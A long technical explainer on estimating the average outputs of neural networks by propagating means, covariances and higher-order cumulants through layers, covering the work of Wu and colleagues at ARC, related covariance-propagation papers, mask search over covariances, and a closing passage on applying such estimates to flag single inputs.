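The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which only alternate matrices of weights with a simple function called the activation function. Here that function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each network has n inputs, L hidden layers of n units each, and n outputs, where n is the width. Below, Z is a unit's value before the activation function and X is its value after.

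Every weight is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard starting point for training. The inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator is given the weights of one network and estimates the average of each output over all inputs. If we also averaged over random networks, each average would be 0, because positive and negative weights in the last layer would cancel. But for a single wide network with one hidden layer, an output's average typically differs from 0 by about 0.8.

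The baseline is sampling, which has a mean squared error of V/N with N random inputs, where V is the variance of the output. Wu and colleagues divide every error by V, so the error of sampling becomes exactly 1/N. Each sample takes about n² steps per layer.

### From one layer to the next

At the input, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0. The algorithm then computes each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer.

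The weight matrices are the easy part. Each Z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's X's, and cumulants are linear in each argument, so

κ(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) = Σₐ Σ_b Wᵢₐ Wⱼ_b κ(Xₐ, X_b),

and likewise at every other order. This step introduces no error of its own, but it is the most expensive part of the calculation. At order K it takes about nᴷ⁺¹ steps.

The activation functions are harder, because the rules for arithmetic circuits cover only sums and products. Wu and colleagues use a Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a weighted sum of polynomials suited to a particular Gaussian. The first four Hermite polynomials are 1, x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. If x is a standard Gaussian, the product of any two different ones averages 0. For a unit with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expansion of an activation function φ is

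φ(μ + σx) = c₀ + c₁σx + (c₂σ²/2)(x² − 1) + (c₃σ³/6)(x³ − 3x) + …

Here c₀ is the average of φ over the Gaussian, and cₖ is the kth derivative of that average with respect to μ. For ReLU with mean 0 and variance 1, c₀ is 0.399, c₁ is 0.5, c₂ is 0.399 and c₃ is 0.

The Hermite coefficients already include the effect of each unit's own mean and variance. The remaining terms involve covariances between different units and cumulants of order three or more, and most of these shrink as the network gets wider. In an ordinary power series around zero, many terms contain only means and variances, which don't shrink with width, so the series can't be safely truncated at any order. ReLU has no such series because it has a kink at zero.

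Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ are jointly Gaussian with covariance C, and let aₖ and bₖ be their Hermite coefficients. Then

Cov(φ(Z₁), φ(Z₂)) = a₁b₁C + a₂b₂C²/2 + a₃b₃C³/6 + …

Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, had already derived this formula. Wu and colleagues generalised it to any number of units and to variables that are not Gaussian. For three different units, with dₖ for the coefficients of the third, the main terms are

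κ(φ(Z₁), φ(Z₂), φ(Z₃)) ≈ a₁b₁d₁ κ(Z₁, Z₂, Z₃) + a₂b₁d₁ Cov(Z₁, Z₂)Cov(Z₁, Z₃) + two similar terms.

The products of covariances create three-way interactions. Even if the Z's are exactly Gaussian, so that κ(Z₁, Z₂, Z₃) is zero, the activation function turns their covariances into a third-order cumulant of its outputs.

### Order two on one pair of units

With K = 2, the algorithm tracks all the means, variances and covariances, and treats the Z's in each layer as jointly Gaussian. It uses only the first term of the series for the covariance of two different units.

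Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.5. A unit in the next layer computes U = ReLU(Z₁) − ReLU(Z₂), and we want the average of ReLU(U).

1. ReLU(Z₁) has an average of 0.399, and its square has an average of 0.5. Its variance is therefore 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. The same holds for ReLU(Z₂).
2. The first term of the series gives the covariance of ReLU(Z₁) and ReLU(Z₂) as 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.
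3. U has mean 0 and an estimated variance of 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.432.
4. For a Gaussian with mean 0, ReLU averages 0.399 times the standard deviation. The estimate is 0.399 × 0.657 = 0.262.

The true average is 0.199. The table shows how the estimate changes as we correct the approximations.

| What the estimate uses | Variance of U | Average of ReLU(U) |
|---|---|---|
| Variances only | 0.682 | 0.329 |
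| First term of the covariance series (the order-two method) | 0.432 | 0.262 |
| Exact covariance, 0.145 | 0.391 | 0.249 |
| Exact covariance and the fourth-order cumulant of U | 0.391 | 0.229 |
| True value | 0.391 | 0.199 |

Most of the error comes from treating U as Gaussian. Z₁ and Z₂ are both negative a third of the time, which makes U exactly 0, and a Gaussian variable would almost never be exactly 0. The fourth-order cumulant of U is 0.30, and including it removes part of the error.

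Both approximations are much more accurate in a wide network. At width 256, each unit adds up 256 contributions instead of two, so its distribution is much closer to a Gaussian. The correlations are also weaker, typically about ±1/16 between two units in the first layer. If Z₁ and Z₂ had a covariance of 1/16, the first term of the series would give 0.0156 for the covariance after ReLU, compared with an exact value of 0.0159.

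### Which cumulants are large

Wu and colleagues chose which cumulants to track by working out how quickly each kind shrinks as the width grows. The table gives their bounds, up to constant factors, on the square of a cumulant of the Z's, averaged over the random weights.

| Order | Most cumulants | Cumulants in which every unit appears an even number of times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 1/n | 1 |
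| 3 | 1/n² | none |
| 4 | 1/n³ | 1/n² |
| 5 | 1/n⁴ | none |

The second row shows why repeating a unit matters. Two different units have different random weights, so the contributions to their covariance are negative as often as positive and mostly cancel. In a variance, each weight is multiplied by itself, and these squares add up because they are never negative. The same happens at order four with κ(Zᵢ, Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zⱼ).

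To get a mean squared error of about 1/nᴷ, the estimator has to track every cumulant of order K or less. Most cumulants of order K + 1 have an average square of 1/nᴷ, which is small enough to ignore. Exceptions arise only when K is odd, because K + 1 is then even and the cumulants in the last column are too large to leave out. With K = 1, these are the variances, which don't shrink as n grows.

The algorithm tracks only the sum of these extra cumulants over all the units, called the full trace. For K = 1, the full trace is the sum of the variances. Each unit in the next layer mixes all n units with random weights, so the average variance matters much more than how the variance is spread among the units. The order-one algorithm therefore stores n means and one average variance.

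Repeated units also cause errors in the activation step. If we apply the covariance series to a single unit of variance 1, then C is 1 and its powers don't shrink. For ReLU the terms are 0.25, 0.080, 0, 0.007 and so on, and they add up to the output variance, 0.341. Stopping after the first term makes this variance 27% too small, however wide the network is.

The worked example avoided this by averaging the square of ReLU(Z₁) directly. Wu and colleagues do the same at every order with what they call power cumulants, which replace a repeated variable with a power of that variable. For instance,

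κ(X₁, X₁, X₂) = Cov(X₁², X₂) − 2E[X₁]Cov(X₁, X₂).

No variable appears twice in any cumulant on the right-hand side. To calculate Cov(X₁², X₂), the algorithm expands φ² for the first unit and φ for the second. The Hermite coefficients then include the contributions that don't shrink, and the algorithm can safely cut off the rest of the series.

At width 256, tracking every cumulant up to order four includes 32,896 variances and covariances, 2.8 million third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones. The list of tracked cumulants is the same for every network of that width, so nobody can tailor it to a particular answer. A fixed rule can still be biased, but here the proof limits the total effect of everything the rule omits.

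### Tracking a little more, and storing it in less space

Wu and colleagues also tried one of the options between successive values of K, an "augmented" version that adds the parts of higher-order cumulants that take little compute but still noticeably affect the error. For K = 3, the basic algorithm stores a single number for all the fourth-order cumulants. The augmented version stores an n × n table, whose entry for units i and j is the sum of κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₐ, Xₐ) over all units a. The error still shrinks as 1/n³, but with a smaller constant, and the leading term of the running time stays the same.

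Their "factorized" version tracks the same cumulants as the basic one and returns the same estimates, but it stores the largest table more compactly. For K = 3, the third-order cumulants fill a table with n³ entries. Much of that table consists of products of covariances, as the formula for three units shows, so the algorithm can write it with three smaller tables A, B and C:

κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ) = Σₘ Aᵢₘ Bⱼₘ Cₖₘ, averaged over the possible orders of i, j and k.

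To pass through a weight matrix, the algorithm multiplies A, B and C by the weights without writing out the full table. This takes about n³ steps instead of n⁴. But A, B and C grow by 6n columns at every layer, so later layers take longer.

For K of 3 or more, the running time of the basic version is proportional to L × nᴷ⁺¹, and that of the factorized version to L² × nᴷ. Factorizing therefore removes a factor of the width n but adds a factor of the depth L. At width 256 and K = 3, with 4 hidden layers, the factorized version needs roughly a fifth as many operations as the basic version, based on the leading terms of the paper's operation counts. The two counts become equal at about 27 layers.

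### What Wu and colleagues proved

Both theorems concern networks with a fixed number of hidden layers, random Gaussian weights and polynomial activation functions, and describe what happens as the width n grows. The target mean squared error, averaged over the random weights, is ε². It may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

By the first theorem, the basic algorithm reaches an error proportional to ε² in time proportional to n²/ε², the same as sampling. By the second, if ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², the factorized version takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster than sampling by a factor of n, apart from constants.

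The first theorem guarantees only a tie because K has to be a whole number. If the target is exactly 1/n³, the basic algorithm with K = 3 takes about n⁴ steps, while sampling needs n³ samples at n² steps each, or n⁵ steps in all. If the target is only slightly below 1/n², the algorithm still has to use K = 3 and n⁴ steps, but sampling needs only slightly more than n⁴. The factorized version would need n³ steps.

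ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorems don't cover the networks in most of the experiments. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to functions like ReLU, but they would first have to show that cutting off the series introduces little error. They expect a fixed number of terms to become more accurate as the width grows, but they don't expect the full series to converge for a network of any given width.

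The theorems also treat the depth as a constant, so they don't show how the error grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. Sampling error divided by the variance of the output doesn't depend on depth.

### The comparison with sampling

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, with K from 1 to 4. They ran each configuration with five random seeds. To find the true averages, they ran every network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs.

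The factorized versions did best. At width 256, with 2 hidden layers, they outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same amount of computation. With 4 hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With 8, they began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than chance would, improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of 10.

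The conjectured effect of depth explains why the algorithm does worse than sampling at 8 layers. At K = 4, going from 4 layers to 8 would multiply the error by 2⁴ = 16 and the compute for the factorized version by about 3.6, while the compute for sampling only doubles. Together, these changes reduce the algorithm's advantage by a factor of nearly 30, enough to turn a tenfold advantage into a disadvantage. According to the theory, the algorithm would regain its advantage at 8 layers if the network were wide enough. In narrow, deep networks, raising K sometimes made the estimates worse.

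The error fell with width as predicted. For networks with 4 hidden layers, it closely followed 1/nᴷ once n was large. Networks with two other activation functions, GELU and tanh, gave similar results.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations, which somewhat favours the algorithms. The order of the units in a cumulant doesn't matter, so a full table contains many copies of each number. The existing code computes all the copies, but Wu and colleagues leave this redundant work out of the count because a better program could avoid it. In actual running time, the algorithms still beat sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that they often lose to sampling on deeper networks, and that ARC did not seriously try to optimise them for the hardware.

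Wu and colleagues also tested the algorithm without power cumulants and without the extra trace for odd K. The error no longer fell as the networks got wider, and the method could no longer compete with sampling. In this reduced version, order one assumes that every variance is 1, and order two uses the first term of the series for variances as well as covariances, which causes the 27% error described above. ARC says it discovered both details only after it set out to outperform sampling. Tracking more cumulants would not have made up for the missing details, since the error did not fall with width at any order tested.

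The algorithm's advantage over sampling is larger for rare events. In one test, the final activation function output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the small probability of exceeding 3. With as much computation as sampling uses on 5,695 inputs, the order-three algorithm estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error below 30%. A sample of that size would usually contain no such event, so sampling would return 0.

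Deep networks remain the main weakness, even with random weights. In June 2026, ARC invited others to improve on its algorithms in a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). AIcrowd, which runs the contest, accepts sampling and mixed methods as well as estimates worked out from the weights. One setting has width 256 and 32 layers, four times the depth at which the order-four algorithm began to lose. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey from August 2026, covers only the methods that entrants published. It cites one entrant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than the entrant's own, and that nearly all of those 864 were undocumented.

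An automatically discovered formula might predict the averages well but have no theory behind it. In the forum discussion of *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a commenter asked whether such a formula would be of any use. ARC replied that it expected to learn something from any algorithm with a very low error for the compute it used, although it remained to be seen how well this would work.

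### Earlier formulas for covariances

Tracking cumulants only up to order two has a longer history, mostly in research on how uncertainty about a network's inputs affects its outputs. Wright and colleagues measured the error of their series for two ReLU units with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, over a wide range of means. The largest error in the covariance was 0.020 with only the first term, the same as in the worked example above, and 0.0004 with four terms.

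They also tried the method on whole networks. For random networks with 4 layers of 100 units, the output variance estimated by sampling was on average 1% higher than the value from their formula. They got similar agreement for a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. In that test the inputs varied only by random noise added to one image at a time, so it gives little evidence of how well the method captures variation in the network's activations between images.

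*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives exact formulas for the covariance after ReLU, GELU and three other activation functions, so the series no longer needs to be cut off. The formulas assume that the inputs to the activation function are jointly Gaussian. They also cover residual layers, which add a linear function of the layer's input to its output. For a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, the resulting means and covariances are exact.

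With more layers, the Gaussian assumption can still fail badly. Kuang and Lin give an example in which a hidden unit is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next unit outputs some large number α if the hidden unit exceeds 3. The true output is always 0. But the method replaces the hidden unit with a Gaussian of mean 1 and variance 1, which exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time. It therefore estimates the average output as about 0.023α, an error that grows without limit as α increases.

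Exact covariances would make little difference in wide random networks because, according to Wu and colleagues, the error from using only the first term is of lower order in the width than the error that remains anyway. Kuang and Lin's guarantee applies instead to a fixed network as the variation in its inputs becomes small. For smooth activation functions and a suitably smoothed measure of error, they proved that the error shrinks with the square of the input variance. Replacing the network with a linear approximation generally gives an error that shrinks only in proportion to the variance.

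Wu and colleagues also credit Fischer and colleagues, who in 2022 used Hermite-type expansions to track cumulants through networks, including trained classifiers. That work focused on covariances. The 2026 paper adds higher-order cumulants and a proof of how much each order improves accuracy in a wide random network.

### Why trained weights are different

The bounds on the size of each cumulant depend on the weights being independent and random. Training adjusts all the weights together, so the cumulants of a trained network may exceed those bounds.

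Suppose training gives two units the same incoming weights. Their correlation is then 1 at any width. If each has mean 0 and variance 1, the order-two algorithm estimates their covariance after ReLU as 0.25, but the true value is 0.341. Power cumulants don't help because the algorithm treats the two units as different, even though they behave like a single repeated unit.

Kuang and Lin's exact formula would correct this covariance, but no formula for pairs can detect every relation. As in the coin-toss example, K + 1 values of ±1 can have a product that is always 1 even though any K of them are independent. Every cumulant that links K or fewer of them is then 0, and the one that links them all is 1, so an algorithm that stops at order K misses the relation. Tracking order K + 1 as well would detect it, but at width 256 that takes about 256 times as much computation to find a single cumulant.

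Wu and colleagues tried once to use their estimates in training. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using the order-two algorithm instead of samples to estimate the difference between them. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation. They suggest the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights moved away from their random starting values. Another possible reason is that sampling errors differ from step to step and partly average out, whereas the algorithm's errors are systematic.

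ARC's matching sampling principle allows for a short explanation of how the weights came about. A random network needs almost no explanation, and ARC compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. ARC suspects that the estimator for a trained network will need "advice" about which higher-order cumulants to track, and that this advice will have to be updated after every training step. Updating it would be the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder.

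## Trained classifiers: choosing which covariances between activations to keep

Training removes the guarantee that made a fixed rule for tracking cumulants work in wide random networks. A few covariances may now matter a great deal and most not at all, so an estimator needs a way to choose which to keep. The first question is how much of a real classifier's behaviour means and covariances can capture.

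### Classifying digits from means and covariances

Fischer, René and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, tested this on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. For each digit, they replaced all the images with the mean of every pixel and the covariance of every pair of pixels, about 308,000 numbers. They then passed these numbers through the network one layer at a time, treating the values that enter each hidden layer's activation function as Gaussian.

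A smaller task from the same paper shows why we must keep separate statistics for each class. One class of points clusters around (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and the other around (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). In both classes each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 0.3. Up to second order, the classes differ only in the covariance between the coordinates, which is 0.25 in the first class and −0.25 in the second. If we pool the classes, the covariance is 0 and this difference is lost.

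Suppose a hidden unit computes z = x₁ + x₂ and applies the activation function z + z²/2, which Fischer and colleagues used in many of their tests. Since z has mean 0, the unit's average output is half the variance of z. In the first class that variance is 0.3 + 0.3 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.1, so the average is 0.55. In the second class the variance is 0.1, so the average is 0.05. The activation function turns a difference in covariance into a difference in means, which the output layer can use. An estimator that didn't track the covariance between x₁ and x₂ would get an average of 0.3 for both classes.

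The MNIST networks had one to four hidden layers of 100 units. Fischer and colleagues trained them to minimise the squared error, which depends only on the mean and variance of the outputs for each class. They could therefore calculate the error from the propagated statistics and train a network without showing it any images. The table compares three kinds of training, with every network tested on real images.

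| Training data | Accuracy on real test images |
|---|---|
| Real images | about 94% or more |
| Artificial images drawn from a Gaussian for each digit | 2.4 points lower |
| Means and covariances only, passed through the layers | 3.3 points lower |

The artificial images lack the higher-order structure of real digits, but the network can still create and use higher-order correlations in its hidden layers. In the last row, the hidden layers are treated as Gaussian, which removes those correlations too, and performance drops by only another 0.9 points. Most of the total drop therefore comes from simplifying the input.

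Fischer and colleagues also built a task whose two classes have the same means and covariances but opposite third-order cumulants. Networks trained on samples reached about 96% accuracy, while the method using means and covariances did no better than guessing. Adding the input's higher-order cumulants to the calculation for the first layer alone brought the method's accuracy close to that of the trained networks. The first layer converts these cumulants into means and covariances, which are enough for the calculation in later layers.

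On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, training on the statistics gave 37.6% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for training on images. The statistics may have done better because they average over all 50,000 training images, whereas ordinary training uses 100 at a time. Both figures are far below those of convolutional networks, which detect the same local patterns all over an image. Fischer and colleagues think these networks do better by using structure in the data beyond its means and covariances.

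These accuracies show that low-order statistics are enough to train a fairly good classifier. An estimator instead has to predict the outputs of a classifier already trained on real data. Fischer and colleagues compared predicted and true outputs only for the task with clusters of points, using a separate Gaussian for each cluster. The predicted distribution of outputs stayed close to the true one after training, but the mismatch was larger than with random weights and grew with depth. They kept every covariance throughout, so we can't tell from their results which ones could be omitted.

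### Low orders first, higher orders later

How well low-order statistics explain a network depends on how long it has trained. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained the same convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on artificial images drawn from one Gaussian per class. The two versions were equally accurate on real photographs for about the first 50 training steps, after which the one trained on real photographs became more accurate. Networks trained on artificial images from better generative models, which reproduce some higher-order structure, matched its accuracy for 1,000 to 2,000 steps. In their mathematical analysis, a single artificial neuron first uses the difference between the class means, then the covariances, and then fourth-order cumulants.

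In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose and colleagues (2024) trained networks on real data and tested them on synthetic data with the same low-order statistics but otherwise as random as possible. The networks did well on this synthetic data early in training and lost this ability later. An estimator that uses only the means and covariances of the input in effect evaluates the network on such data, so its estimate of the network's accuracy should be reasonable early on and become too low as training continues.

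Image generators also learn pairwise statistics before higher-order ones, according to *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026). In language models, the counterpart of a low-order statistic is the frequency of single words and short sequences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes language models as approximating these frequencies well early in training. *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion* (2025) measured the cumulants of a language model's output scores and found that they all rose during training before levelling off.

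The reason for this order is less certain. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, happen to be easy to describe with low-order statistics. If so, a data set whose most common pattern is a three-way relation could require third-order cumulants from the start.

### Refitting a Gaussian at every layer

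The method of Fischer and colleagues belongs to a family that Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, describes in general terms. One first picks a family of simple distributions, such as all Gaussians. The estimator then repeats two steps for each layer:

1. **Deduction.** Work out exactly what the layer does to the current distribution.
2. **Projection.** Replace the result, which is usually too complicated to store, with the closest member of the simple family.

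The calculation would be exact without the second step. For Gaussians, "closest" usually means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode samples using the wrong distribution. The closest Gaussian by this measure has the same mean and covariances as the original distribution, so projecting means calculating those and discarding everything else.

We can choose when to project. Wu considers applying ReLU to one unit at a time and refitting after each, which avoids calculating the covariance of two ReLU outputs directly. For two units with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.5, the first ReLU halves the covariance to 0.25 and the second halves it again to 0.125. The first term of the Hermite series also gave 0.125, but the exact covariance is 0.145. Wu prefers to apply both ReLUs together and calculate the covariance numerically.

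Nobody gives an estimator like this a list of covariances to keep, so it isn't obvious what counts as the argument. Wu gives two possible answers. The argument may have been absorbed into the estimator's design, or it may consist of the choice of simple family and how to project onto it.

Wu and a co-author tried estimators based on covariance propagation on small transformers with one, two and four layers. The estimators performed poorly because the true activations were far from Gaussian. Wu had more success with recurrent networks of fewer than 100 parameters, which read a few numbers one by one and output the position of the second largest. For these networks, the estimator keeps a mixture of up to 10,000 Gaussians. At each ReLU, it splits every Gaussian into a part where the unit is positive and a part where it is negative, fits a new Gaussian to each part, and discards the least probable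 Gaussians when there are too many.

Wu used this estimate of accuracy as a training objective. Accuracy on a fixed sample can't serve as one, because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes any answer. Training on the estimate usually raised the accuracy of networks that standard training could not improve further. An objective based on sampling, designed as a smooth substitute for accuracy, usually raised it more. In one network that Wu discusses in detail, the estimate was many percentage points too low, but it rose and fell with the true accuracy. Such an estimate is good enough for training, but it doesn't explain why the accuracy has the value it has.

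### A yes or no for every pair

One way to restore an explicit argument is to attach a mask to each layer's covariance matrix. The mask marks each pair of units as "keep" or "drop", and the estimator sets the dropped covariances to zero. It always keeps means and variances. A layer of 100 units has 4,950 pairs, so the masks for four such layers contain 19,800 choices.

Even if a mask removes every covariance in one layer, new ones appear in the next layer between units that take input from the same earlier unit. The next layer's mask determines whether the estimator keeps them.

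The proposal is to search for the masks with the least total surprise. To score a mask, we run the network on some inputs, record the outputs, and calculate how improbable they are under the Gaussian that the estimator predicts for the output layer. Then we add a penalty for the mask, using one of the three discussed for the Boolean circuit.

Suppose the output is the sum of two Gaussian units, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. The output's true variance is 3, but an estimator that masks out the pair predicts 2. This error adds an average of 0.068 bits of surprise per output. If keeping a pair takes 1 bit, keeping this one saves more bits than it takes, on average, once 15 outputs are recorded.

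Networks may make a similar tradeoff themselves. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with an ideal compressor that has to describe both a model and the data the model fails to predict. As training data increased, both moved from simple but misleading features to more complex ones, in the same order. This gives some reason to hope that a low total surprise would pick out the features a network uses, although the experiment didn't involve masks.

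The search is hard. Adding one pair at a time can fail at the first step, because some covariances affect the output only in combination, like the three pairs in the first arithmetic circuit. Starting from the full list and deleting pairs avoids this problem, but requires calculating every covariance at least once. Some masks also produce a matrix that cannot be the covariance matrix of any Gaussian, as happened in the chain of variables when the missing covariance was set to zero. The estimator then has no probability distribution from which to calculate surprise.

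A mask can also score well only because its errors cancel. The covariances come from the weights, but the recorded outputs determine which ones are kept, and 19,800 choices allow many ways for errors to cancel. The penalty for each pair limits this. Testing the chosen mask on new outputs would also help, although errors that cancel on average would still cancel there.

### Calculated covariances and measured ones

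So far the estimator has calculated each layer's covariances from those of the previous layer. One could instead run the network on many inputs, measure the covariances in every layer, and apply the mask to them. Measured covariances don't inherit errors from earlier layers, and they are available even when the Gaussian approximation is poor.

Fitting a Gaussian to each layer separately, however, loses the connection between layers. The mean of the last Gaussian is just the average of the sampled outputs, so we could mask out every covariance in the earlier layers and get the same estimate. This is equivalent to Monte Carlo sampling. The Gaussians describe the activations but don't explain how one layer's activations lead to the next layer's.

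A compromise is to penalize inconsistency between layers. Pushing each layer's fitted Gaussian through the next set of weights gives a prediction for the next layer, and the penalty measures how far that prediction is from the Gaussian fitted there. If the penalty is low, the covariances kept in one layer roughly account for those in the next. This restores some of the connection between layers, but the estimate of the final average can still come from the samples.

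Fischer and colleagues make a more useful choice of what to measure and what to calculate. They measure the statistics of the images, since no formula for handwritten digits exists, and calculate everything after that from the weights. They therefore take the data as given and explain what the network does with it.

Measured correlations are also noisy. With 1,000 samples, two unrelated units will typically show a correlation of about 0.03, positive or negative. Among 4,950 unrelated pairs, more than 200 would show a correlation stronger than 0.06. A mask that kept every pair above some threshold would therefore include many chance correlations unless the threshold was fairly high.

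The standard statistical tool for this problem is the graphical lasso. It finds the inverse covariance matrix that maximizes the log-probability of the samples minus a penalty proportional to the total size of the matrix's off-diagonal entries. The penalty makes many of those entries exactly zero, and each zero removes a direct link between two variables. This automates the covariance selection described for the chain of variables. A computer can reliably find the best solution, unlike in a search over yes/no masks, and the result is always a valid Gaussian.

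But the graphical lasso selects pairs by how well they describe the activations. It would keep a strong correlation between two units that don't affect the output, and might drop a weak one that the next layer multiplies by a large weight. A mask chosen by the surprise of the outputs would favor the weak correlation over the strong one.

The method can choose badly even by its own standard. Suppose X, Y and Z form a chain, with noise-free correlations of 0.9 between neighbours and 0.81 between X and Z. The method should drop the link between X and Z. But the penalty shrinks the two strong correlations, so the path through Y no longer accounts for the full 0.81, and the method keeps a direct link to make up part of the difference. If the penalty applies only to off-diagonal entries, the link disappears only when the penalty reaches 0.8, and by then the fitted correlations between neighbours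 have fallen from 0.9 to 0.1. If the true correlations between neighbours are 0.5 or less, any penalty removes the link.

### The list depends on the variables

How many covariances we need to keep depends on which quantities we choose to describe. Suppose two units, x and y, have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, so that a mask has to keep one pair. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees and use these two variables instead:

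u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2

The variances of u and v are 1.9 and 0.1, and their covariance is (Var(x) − Var(y))/2 = 0. The mask can now be empty, although the network has not changed and no information is missing. If the next step needs the covariance of x and y, the estimator can recover it as (1.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.9.

Every covariance matrix has a rotation that removes all the covariances between variables. We should therefore count the rotation's complexity as part of the explanation. Otherwise the best mask would always be empty, and counting its pairs would be uninformative. Specifying an arbitrary rotation of 100 variables takes 4,950 angles, exactly the number of covariances it removes. A change of variables simplifies the explanation only if it is simpler than an arbitrary rotation or serves several purposes.

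Removing the covariances also doesn't make the variables independent unless they are Gaussian. Wu's work on transformers includes a measured example, in which the task was to estimate how often random inputs would make a small language model output a particular token (a word or part of a word). The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, too low to measure with the 65,536 runs each method could use.

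Wu's "quadratic logit decomposition" records the last layer's activations on all 65,536 inputs and changes variables so that every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0. It then splits each set of activations into its component along one chosen direction and the remainder. If the two parts are independent, any first part can be paired with any second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion. The table shows the average loss on eight kinds of input. A perfect estimate would score 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7.

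| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Best method that searches for suitable inputs | 1.37 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The decomposition beat a constant guess, but by less in the larger models. Methods that sample inputs likely to produce the token, then correct for the biased sampling, did better at every model size. Using many more samples improved the decomposition only up to a point. Wu concludes that the remaining error comes from assuming that uncorrelated parts are independent.

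Learned features are a more ambitious change of variables. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network, to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They hope that each feature corresponds to something the model represents, such as a topic or a grammatical role. Individual units are often strongly correlated because each takes part in many features. If the features are closer to independent than the units are, an estimator that assumes independence will make smaller errors while keeping fewer covariances.

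Suppose two features are each active on 1% of inputs and never at the same time. They are not independent, but their correlation is only about −0.01. If we presume independence, we would predict that both are active on one input in 10,000 instead of none, which is a harmless error for most purposes.

However, a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 units contains about 2.1 million numbers. It also raises the number of possible pairs from about 131,000 to 8.4 million, so the features have to be independent enough for the estimator to leave nearly all of those pairs off its list. Surprise accounting would count the dictionary as well as the list, and whether using a dictionary lowers the total depends on how much each parameter is taken to add. Activation functions also act on units rather than features, so the estimator has to convert back to units at every layer or learn how each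 layer maps one dictionary to the next.

### What a layer-by-layer model forgets

There are some relations that no mask over the covariances within a layer can capture, whatever the variables. Let h be a complicated function that turns a string of bits x into a single bit that looks random. The first layer of a network outputs x and y = h(x). The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the result equals y and 0 otherwise, so its output is always 1.

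A layer-by-layer model estimates the probability that h(x) and y agree as 0.5. After the first layer, y is uncorrelated with any bit of x or any simple combination of those bits, so the model represents x as random bits and y as an independent coin toss. In the second layer, it treats h(x) as another independent coin toss, and two such tosses agree half the time. Keeping the full covariance matrix gives the same estimate as an empty mask, because the matrix contains no useful covariances.

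Treating y as random is reasonable, and so is treating the second calculation of h(x) as random, but the two approximations make the same error on every input. By the time the model reaches the second layer, it has discarded the fact that y came from h.

A model of both layers together can retain it. Suppose that the two calculations of h use the same gates in the same arrangement. The list can then pair each gate in the first copy with its counterpart in the second. The two copies receive identical inputs, and a gate and its counterpart give the same output whenever their inputs match. It follows, gate by gate, that every pair agrees, including the two final outputs being compared, so the estimate is 1. The list needs about as many pairs as h has gates, and the estimator needs no information about what h does.

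This works because the copies match. A trained network could calculate the same quantity in two layers by different means, with no gate in one layer corresponding to any gate in the other. We would then have to discover that the two calculations are equivalent, which can be very hard. Measuring the activations of both layers on many inputs would immediately show that they are correlated in the samples, but not why.

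### Using the list to flag a single input

The plan that ARC illustrated with the guarded diamond starts with a quantity f, such as whether a model predicts that the diamond will appear safe on camera. On a new input, f differs from its average over the training data, and the aim is to determine how much of that difference the usual explanation covers. Ordinary anomaly detection instead looks for unusual inputs, but how unusual an input looks doesn't determine whether the network processes it in the normal way.

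A list of covariances describes averages, so it needs translating before it can apply to one input. For a gate that multiplies A and B, let a and b be their averages over the training data, and let δA and δB be the amounts by which A and B differ from those averages on the new input. Then

AB = (a + δA)(b + δB) = ab + aδB + bδA + δAδB.

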